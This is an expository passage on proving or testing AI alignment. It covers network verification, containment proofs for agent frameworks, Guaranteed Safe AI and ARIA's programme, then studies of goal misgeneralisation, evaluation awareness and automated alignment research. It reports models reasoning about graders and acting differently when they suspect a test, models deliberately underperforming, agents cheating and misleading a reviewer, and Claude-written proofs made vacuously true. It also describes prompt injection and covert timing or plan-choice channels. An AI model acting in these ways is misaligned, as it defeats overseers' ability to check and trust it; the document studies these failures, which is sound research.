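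Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test, but they all look like *x*₀. The region it covers takes up about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible inputs. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the fraction exaggerates the problem, but a new photograph of the same object will almost always fall outside the region. The developer would need another proof to cover the new photograph, and would first have to know the correct answer for it.

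Larger regions are harder to certify. In one pair of networks trained for verification, the classifier designed for changes of 2/255 was right on 84 per cent of ordinary test images and provably robust on 66 per cent. The one designed for changes of 8/255 was right on 57 per cent and provably robust on 35 per cent.

Verification can extend beyond the neighborhood of a single input. The properties of the collision-avoidance networks cover ranges of physical quantities, and one benchmark of control systems covers every state within fixed limits. Those systems have only two to six input numbers, each with a known physical meaning. An engineer can say what should happen throughout such a space, but nobody can do this for every possible conversation with a language model. Alignment includes situations that nobody foresaw, so proofs about known inputs can't establish it, even with more computing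 power.

### No specification of alignment over text

A verifier needs the property it checks to be written as a formula. The competition's format supports conditions on a network's input and output numbers, including comparisons between several networks. A language model's output numbers are scores for each possible next token, so a formula could require one token to score higher than another for every input in some region. Nobody has written such a formula for "does what its users intend", and faster verifiers would still need one.

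The sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP shows how much can be lost in translating a requirement about text into numbers. Its networks classify medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human. Variations with the same meaning were generated from each relevant sentence. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, converted the variations into lists of numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains them all. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the right label to every point in the box.

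The winner solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. Each proof covers only the points in the box, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside it. Each proof also covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT. Even proofs for all the instances would therefore not establish that the system recognises every way of asking whether it is human.

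When no formula can express the desired property, a second network can check the result. In the image-generation benchmark, the generator should draw a vehicle at a requested distance, but no simple formula can calculate how far away a vehicle in a picture appears to be. The benchmark therefore includes a second network that estimates the distance, and the property to be proved is that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, so if both are wrong in the same way, the proof is still valid even though the vehicle is at the wrong distance.

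A developer could train a network to judge whether a language model's replies are aligned, then try to prove that the replies always score well. But the proof would inherit every mistake in the judge, including the ones that make reward hacking possible. Developers can more easily specify exact properties for the software around a model.

### Gaps between the proof and the running network

Many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results, and a network proved to stay just within a limit may violate it when run.

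Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the stated constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise another tool that claimed a proof.

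Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the standard software also rounds. Verifiers can instead include rounding errors in their bounds. PyRAT's developers report that their tool, which came third, does this on ordinary processors. This narrows the gap, but the proof then depends on assumptions about how the deployed system does its arithmetic.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. The organisers penalised one answer from alpha-beta-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, a new tool. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, received no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. That is encouraging, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if the correct answer is already known or another tool finds a counterexample.

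Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but users have to trust a verifier's claim that a property holds unless it comes with a proof they can check. Some researchers are developing verifiers that write out each proof so that a simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so most of its current results depend on trusting the verifiers.

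### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A different way to reduce the work is to examine a network's weights to find out what algorithm it has learned, then use that knowledge in the proof. The first step is called mechanistic interpretability. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The transformers' task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

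Their theorems state that a network's average score over all inputs is at least some number *b*, which is a global property, unlike local robustness. Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never overestimates any network's average score, and a run of that program on the network's actual weights. The proof's length is roughly the amount of computation in that run.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues found this feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

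They then examined the weights. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest number in the input dominates, and they copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. These findings allowed a proof that checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst possible order. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer.

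Using more of the explanation made the proofs shorter but the guarantees weaker. One proof with about 2²¹ operations guaranteed 70.2 per cent accuracy. Proofs of similar length using other strategies guaranteed almost nothing, as little as 0.0003 per cent, although the networks' actual accuracy was unchanged.

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add between −0.01 and 0.01 to an output. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about 0.1. Without information about how the terms combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. With 10,000 terms, the total is typically no more than about 1, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues identify these accumulating errors as a key challenge for the method. A large language model would have far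 more unexplained parts, and most of what it does has no description as short as "copy the largest number".

Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation should lead to a tighter bound and a shorter proof. This use doesn't require a complete guarantee, because even a weak bound can show that one explanation is better than another. Proving alignment this way would still require a scoring rule. Gross and colleagues note that their theorem can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Understanding the weights could therefore shorten a proof of alignment, but it couldn't supply the definition of alignment the proof needs.

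## Proofs about the software around a model

An *agentic framework* is the software that turns an agent's text output into file edits, commands and web requests. Frameworks are written in normal programming languages, so established methods of program verification can be used on them. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses these methods to limit an agent's actions without proving anything about its network. The paper compares the result to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

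### A proof that ignores the network

The method needs a *typed action interface*, a fixed list of the kinds of action an agent can request. The coding agent's list might be:

- Read(path)
- Write(path, text)
- RunTests
- Send(destination, data)

The framework responds to each request with a *boundary event*, which is either an external effect or nothing. The data rule then requires that if the event is a transfer to destination *d*, then *d* is on the approved list *S*.

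Suppose the framework handles a Send request by transmitting the data if the destination is in *S* and otherwise doing nothing. A Send request can then cause a transfer only to a destination in *S*, which the rule allows. No other request causes a transfer, so every step obeys the rule, and so does every sequence of steps. The length of this proof depends on the number of branches in the framework's code, not on the number of weights in the network.

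Moon and Varshney represent the network as a *havoc oracle*, a procedure that can return any action on the list at any time. Their proof has to cover every choice the oracle could make, so it also covers a network that is trying to deceive its users, or a new version with different weights.

A real framework does more than check addresses, so the proof uses two descriptions of it. The *abstract model* contains little more than the policy, and the *operational model* follows the program's actual logic. The theorem has two premises:

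1. The abstract model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
2. The operational model *refines* the abstract one. They start in matching states, the abstract model can match every step of the operational model using the same action, and whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the operational step.

The two premises imply that every step of the operational model obeys the policy, regardless of what chose the actions. The proof matches each run of the operational model, step by step, with a run of the abstract model. The first premise makes each abstract step safe, and the second carries that safety over to the matching operational step. This argument is short, and most of the work is in proving the premises for a particular framework.

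### The PocketFlow demonstration

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent's task as a graph. Each node does some work and then emits a label that determines which node runs next. The interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

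They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that accepts a program only if it can prove the stated conditions. Dafny checked each path through the graph in at most 2.5 seconds and then translated the verified program into Python. The researchers tested the Python version with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. PocketFlow is a very small example, though. They name larger frameworks such as LangChain as the next step and leave open whether the method can handle dozens of kinds of action.

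### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee holds only if every external effect passes through the verified interface. The coding agent can easily break this condition because it writes some of the tests that RunTests executes, and a test is a program that could open its own network connection without making a Send request. Moon and Varshney warn that an interface with a general command line is only as safe as the command line itself.

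The company could run the tests on a machine whose only connection passes through the boundary, but then the guarantee depends on that sandbox. Moon and Varshney rate the evidence for ordinary sandboxes as only empirical. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that had existed for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

The theorem describes the operational model, not the Python code that a computer executes. Users have to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler, as well as the small piece of code that converts the network's text into typed actions. The model also leaves out timing, hardware behaviour and interactions between programs running at once. For example, an agent could encode a password in the pauses between approved requests, and the model could not represent this.

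The company can prove that the agent makes no network call outside a given list, because that property involves only actions and destinations. It can't prove in this way that the code the agent writes is honest. The policy could restrict where the agent writes, or reject any text that contains a known password. But a sound login system and one with a deliberate weakness are both text in a permitted file, and telling them apart requires an account of what the code is for. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation for the same reason.

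They argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because the program that has to match the proof is ordinary code. This is true for actions that pass through the interface, but a more capable model may be better at finding a way around it. Any mistake in the assumptions therefore becomes more dangerous, even though the theorem is unchanged.

### Verification below and beside the framework

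Verifying the software underneath is one way to strengthen the assumptions. An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use the memory, files and network. Klein and colleagues published a formal verification of a small kernel called seL4 in 2009. HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, later used verified components including seL4 in real vehicles. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that these components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, even on a helicopter with a crew.

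A verified kernel could enforce the ban on network access during the coding agent's tests, which would replace part of the company's trust in its sandbox with a proof. But the seL4 proof, like Moon and Varshney's, assumes that the hardware works correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It separates the user's trusted instructions from untrusted data and runs the agent's program in an interpreter that controls where information can flow. Suppose the documentation for a library contains an instruction to post the project's passwords on a public site that is in *S*. A rule that checks only destinations would allow the post, but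 a rule about information flow could block it by forbidding passwords from reaching any public site. That rule still couldn't establish that the agent's code is honest, because it restricts where information goes and doesn't check whether the code does what the user wanted.

### From actions to outcomes

Moon and Varshney don't need to model the outside world because their policy covers nothing beyond the boundary. Guaranteeing that an agent's actions won't injure anyone requires modeling what those actions cause. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposed scheme, Guaranteed Safe AI, does this with a mathematical model of the environment, called a world-model. The verifier then has to prove that the system meets its specification according to that model.

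Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety a successful version would provide. The lowest level for world-models is having none. Higher levels include, in ascending order, a learned black-box simulator, a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The highest level also has no world-model, but there the specification must hold in every possible world. The data rule comes close to this because it restricts transfers regardless of what is at the other end.

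Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system could, at least in principle, satisfy completely. "Keep the chance of a collision below one in a million" meets this condition, so a system that has achieved it has no reason to optimise further. They also recommend specifying a whole system when its parts are too hard to specify. For example, an engineer can define a collision by the positions of the car and the pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph.

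Some of their examples need very little modelling of the world. In one, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the specification is that both versions behave identically. This specification covers part of what the action boundary misses, because the original program defines what the new code should do, whereas a request for a new feature has no such reference.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence is to build systems that provably satisfy human requirements. They reason that an AI system's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so society could require even an inscrutable system to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends. A simple *gatekeeper* program would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed.

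This division of labour makes sense because proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. The AI system that finds the proof can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

Tegmark also proposes replacing some networks with code that can be proved correct. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. His team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition to check a program against, but most of the tasks language models perform do not.

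### Critics and the physical world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that a world-model only replaces the problem of showing that a system is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If a plan is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof of its safety holds whatever the exact temperature is. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

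It is difficult to make the model of the environment broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a warehouse robot needs half a second to stop. If the model assumes that people move at no more than 2 metres a second, the robot needs 1 metre of clearance, but the assumption fails if somebody runs. If the model allows for speeds up to 13 metres a second, faster than any human sprinter, the assumption is safe, but the robot needs 6.5 metres of clearance and may never be able to move.

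In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". He also notes that advocates plan to monitor systems while they run, which he thinks would be pointless with a real guarantee. This second criticism is too strong, because a guarantee depends on its world-model, and a monitor can detect when that model stops matching events.

Monitoring works best when there is a safe state to return to. Ammann describes a design in which a verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and show that a simple backup controller could still recover the system. If the advanced controller is about to take the system outside the region where recovery is possible, the backup takes over. This suits an electricity grid better than an agent that might publish a secret, because a backup controller can't undo the disclosure.

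DNA synthesis became the main test case in this dispute. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be proposing that synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied under Ammann's post that they meant a simpler scheme, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show that the machine can't make any others. That is feasible for the same reason as the data rule, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

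Ammann defends a more ambitious version. She argues that one could show that a virus can't infect a human by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and ruling out every way in. The check would err on the side of caution by rejecting some useful gene therapies. But it would pass a virus that destroyed a major food crop, because even a sound model can't correct a specification that leaves out an important kind of harm.

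Even a correct answer can carry a hidden message. If 1,024 plans satisfy the specification, an AI system can convey 10 bits of information through its choice of plan. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that solution or decline to answer. Few programming tasks have a unique solution, so the best option for the coding agent would be her weaker proposal to limit how much information the choice can carry.

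Part of the disagreement is about what advocates are promising. Martinez Suñe argues that Guaranteed Safe AI does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann says the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots because natural language is too open. That excludes the AI systems most people now use. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary.

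### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Since mid-2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has run the largest programme described here. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme to show that advanced AI could work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical safety guarantees. According to Ammann's thesis for the programme, it was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

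ARIA has since changed the programme twice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a dedicated team to train specialised ones had become much less useful. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

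Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. In her thesis, dated May 2026, she acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Teams could apply until 1 July 2026 for funding either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

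ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world, but they still move the programme towards problems where the world-model is simplest. A physical application can take a lot of work. In one earlier project, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals. Verified firewalls would make it harder for AI systems to break into other people's computers, but they wouldn't establish how any AI system behaves.

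### AI-written proofs

Proofs about software have traditionally required scarce specialists, and the effort has grown steeply with the size of the program. AI systems are now reducing that effort. According to Ammann, language models' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 per cent in the year to early 2025. In 2026 Moon and Varshney had two of Anthropic's Claude models write the specification, the operational model and the proof for PocketFlow.

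Dafny checks such proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Dalrymple adds that it is harder to get a faulty program past a proof checker than past a set of tests, since the proof has to cover every case. But a checker can confirm only that a program satisfies its specification, and Moon and Varshney's results show how a specification can go wrong.

The system was run on two agents, one of which looked up documents. The program allowed that agent to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety policy had a place to record tool calls and none to record documents. When the Claude models could see the program's source code, they identified the mismatch and left the record of tool calls empty. The policy "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls, and it did not restrict which documents the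 agent could read.

Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed three automatic checks that Moon and Varshney had added to catch bad specifications. The checks confirmed that the files were well formed, that the proof failed without its key supporting conditions, and that it failed after a language model inserted a deliberate mistake. None of the checks tested whether each safety rule applied to anything.

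When the models had to write the policy without seeing the source code, they recorded document reads as tool calls, and the rule had an effect. Moon and Varshney also recommend checking that every rule applies to at least one event that can happen. This would catch a rule that never applies, but not one that restricts the wrong thing.

AI systems can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to criticise a draft or to find cases where two versions give different results. For the data rule, a model might find that one draft allows the agent to look up arbitrary web addresses and another doesn't. The company still has to decide which draft it wants. When the requirement is "does what its users intend", a model can generate any number of such cases, but each one needs a judgement about what a user meant.

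A proof checker can't tell whether a world-model matches reality. That takes measurement and experiment, which faster proof-writing does little to speed up. In her thesis, Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She leaves open how far people can rely on AI for this work, since that depends partly on how well aligned the AI systems are.

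## Experiments on whether trained behaviour lasts

A verified action boundary limits what an agent can do, but it does not establish how the model behind it will behave. To study that, researchers train a model under one set of conditions, then change the conditions and check whether its good behaviour continues.

### Goal misgeneralisation

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

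The agents kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. A correct reward doesn't prevent it. In CoinRun the coin was worth 10 and everything else 0, as the designers intended. But "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't favour either goal. The failure differs from reward hacking because the agent earns little reward in the new levels.

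When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the failure became much less common. A similar remedy was less effective in a maze game, where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region around that corner. The designers of both games knew which two goals they had to separate, but the developers of a language model would have to guess which of the many differences between training and use will matter.

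Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those goals.

The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. On 950 images from the game, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Predictions of the agent's behaviour based on its reward estimates would therefore have been wrong.

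Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. Let *τ* be the record of what a policy does in the new conditions. The probability *p*_agt(*τ*) is how likely an agent with a goal would be to produce *τ*, averaged over many possible goals, and *p*_dev(*τ*) is the equivalent average for policies that pursue no goal. A policy has misgeneralised if it earns little reward and *p*_agt(*τ*) is, on average, larger than *p*_dev(*τ*). In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it can't show whether a language model has a goal.

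*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the concept from reinforcement learning to every kind of machine learning. Maier and colleagues argue that such failures will persist as models and datasets grow, because only a small fraction of the functions that fit a finite set of training data also behave correctly outside it. This shows that wrong solutions exist but does not show that training will arrive at one, and the 2 per cent result suggests that the choice of data makes a large difference. More capability may not help because, as Ngo and colleagues point out, an agent with a better model of its surroundings may plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

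### Reasoning about graders

A language model's behaviour can also change between training and use if the model responds to signs that it is being tested. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They examined a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the abilities of OpenAI's model o3 and came before any safety training.

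Researchers ran alignment tests on versions of a model from successive points in its training and searched its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. The share of samples in which this text mentioned that the model seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

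A broader habit, called metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. It means reasoning about how somebody might reward, grade or monitor an answer when the task doesn't mention this. In one task, the instructions prohibited using code. The model reasoned that there was no penalty for using it, then that somebody would see if it did, and decided to comply. The behaviour was correct, but the same reasoning could lead the model to break the instruction when it concludes that nobody is watching.

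Between this stage and o3's release, misaligned actions became rarer on one task and more common on another. On a task where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, they fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of samples, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. On a task where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent and metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now acts well on the log task for good reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

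Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* concerns a different danger, that a model which learns to cheat in training may become misaligned more broadly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of that study's tests on their o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's result, because successful reward hacking, the supposed cause, had stayed very rare during this part of o3's training.

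*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the coin agent as a famous case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. The paper instils contrasting beliefs in current models to measure how far they seek reward.

### Agents in tests and at work

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real situations. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in real use.

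The models said in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. But their guesses about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they recognised it. Runs succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, and 22.8 per cent of the time when it thought it should resist prompt injection.

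Suppose the coding agent finds a note in a project folder telling it not to change the files there. If it thinks it is being tested for prompt injection, it may treat the note as a planted instruction and ignore it. A correlation between correct guesses about the test and good behaviour couldn't establish that the guesses affect behaviour, because a more clearly written scenario might cause both. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the agents. Telling them they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised success substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it.

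This is good evidence that a model's interpretation of a test affects its behaviour. The size of the gap is less certain, because the test scenarios only roughly matched the real cases and the study covered only six models from one company.

Other evidence fits the common fear that models behave more safely when they think they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. Three open-weight models each acted unsafely less often in episodes where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of those episodes and 39 per cent of the rest. But suspicion was not assigned at random, and an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, however, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then decided that the test "probably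 wants the pour done", and poured.

A developer therefore can't correct a test score by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error can go either way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measures it with a "safety validity gap":

SVG = |*S*(*c*₁) − *S*(*c*₂)|

where *S* is a safety score and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are two versions of a situation that mean the same but differ in how much they resemble a test. The measure gives the size of the difference but not its direction. A model that acts unsafely in 10 per cent of tests and 25 per cent of real cases has the same gap as a model with those figures reversed, although tests make only one of them look safer than it is. The paper also separates changes in behaviour from traces of recognition inside the network. A network may encode the difference between test and deployment without acting on it.

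A model may suspect it is being tested because the task is odd or because the environment is artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates these two causes using records of real work that staff at Britain's AI Security Institute had done with Claude Code. If the same odd task would also look like a test in real use, the model's suspicion doesn't make the test unrepresentative.

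### Fixes from automated researchers

Some evidence suggests that developers can train good behaviour that generalises. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for better training methods. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the score to decide what to try next. The agents targeted ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, obedience to instructions hidden in data, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an earlier system that reduced sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

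The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. That mean is 0 if the score on any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by improving only some of them.

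Chen and colleagues then tested the top method for each failure on a benchmark that no agent had seen, and results improved there too. For hidden instructions, for example, this benchmark required the model to use tools. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents conversations of one, three or five turns to provoke another. The selected methods beat the untrained baseline for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, which fits the lesson from CoinRun about varied training.

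The agents mitigated the failures but did not remove them. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers, but two complete runs on sycophancy closed only 23 and 29 per cent. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the 28 human researchers couldn't refine their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

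The fixes also lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's check for lost ability missed these drops because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the score came from the Petri audit, which was no longer an independent check because the agent had optimised against it.

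Chen and colleagues confirmed that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent ran the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these methods became a reported result.

The study's results support the claim that developers can substantially reduce failures they already know how to measure, and that the improvement extends to somewhat different situations. But the study didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is an important gap because metagaming grew in o3 during that kind of training.

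### What clean runs can establish

Even a perfect test result leaves some risk. As in the leak tests for the coding agent, *n* independent runs without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. After ten thousand clean runs, the bound is about 300 failures in a million. A developer would need about 3 million clean runs to bring it down to one in a million. The benchmarks in the automated-research study had about 200 examples each on average, so a perfect score on one of that size would give a bound of about 1.5 per cent.

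Repetition can make a sample look larger than it is. If a developer runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times, and the model responds to a given scenario the same way each time, the 10,000 runs contain only 100 independent results, so the bound is 3 per cent.

Differences between testing and use weaken the bound further. Suppose a share *d* of real use is unlike anything in the tests. The tests set no limit on failures there, so the overall bound becomes

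(1 − *d*) × 3/*n* + *d*

With 10,000 clean runs and *d* = 1 per cent, this allows about 10,300 failures in a million runs instead of 300. Unlimited further testing of the same kind would lower that figure only to 10,000. The coin agent is an extreme case. It could pass a million levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and that would be almost no evidence of how it performs with the coin somewhere else.

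If the model recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other *n*(1 − *a*) runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The bound on its failure rate in those conditions is therefore 3/[*n*(1 − *a*)]. At 83.7 per cent, the highest rate of recognition that Infobae reports from OpenAI's study, 10,000 clean runs count as 1,630, and the bound rises to about 1,840 in a million. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. The assumption that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test is pessimistic, and OpenAI's six models behaved worse in the test. But *a* is also hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

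Graders make mistakes too. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles, to 600 in a million for 10,000 runs.

OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues past conversations from their openings. GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in conventional alignment tests as in real traffic. In simulated deployment, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. If the conversations are representative, the remaining problems are sample size (*n* in the calculations above) and the auditor's ability to spot misbehaviour (the grader's accuracy).

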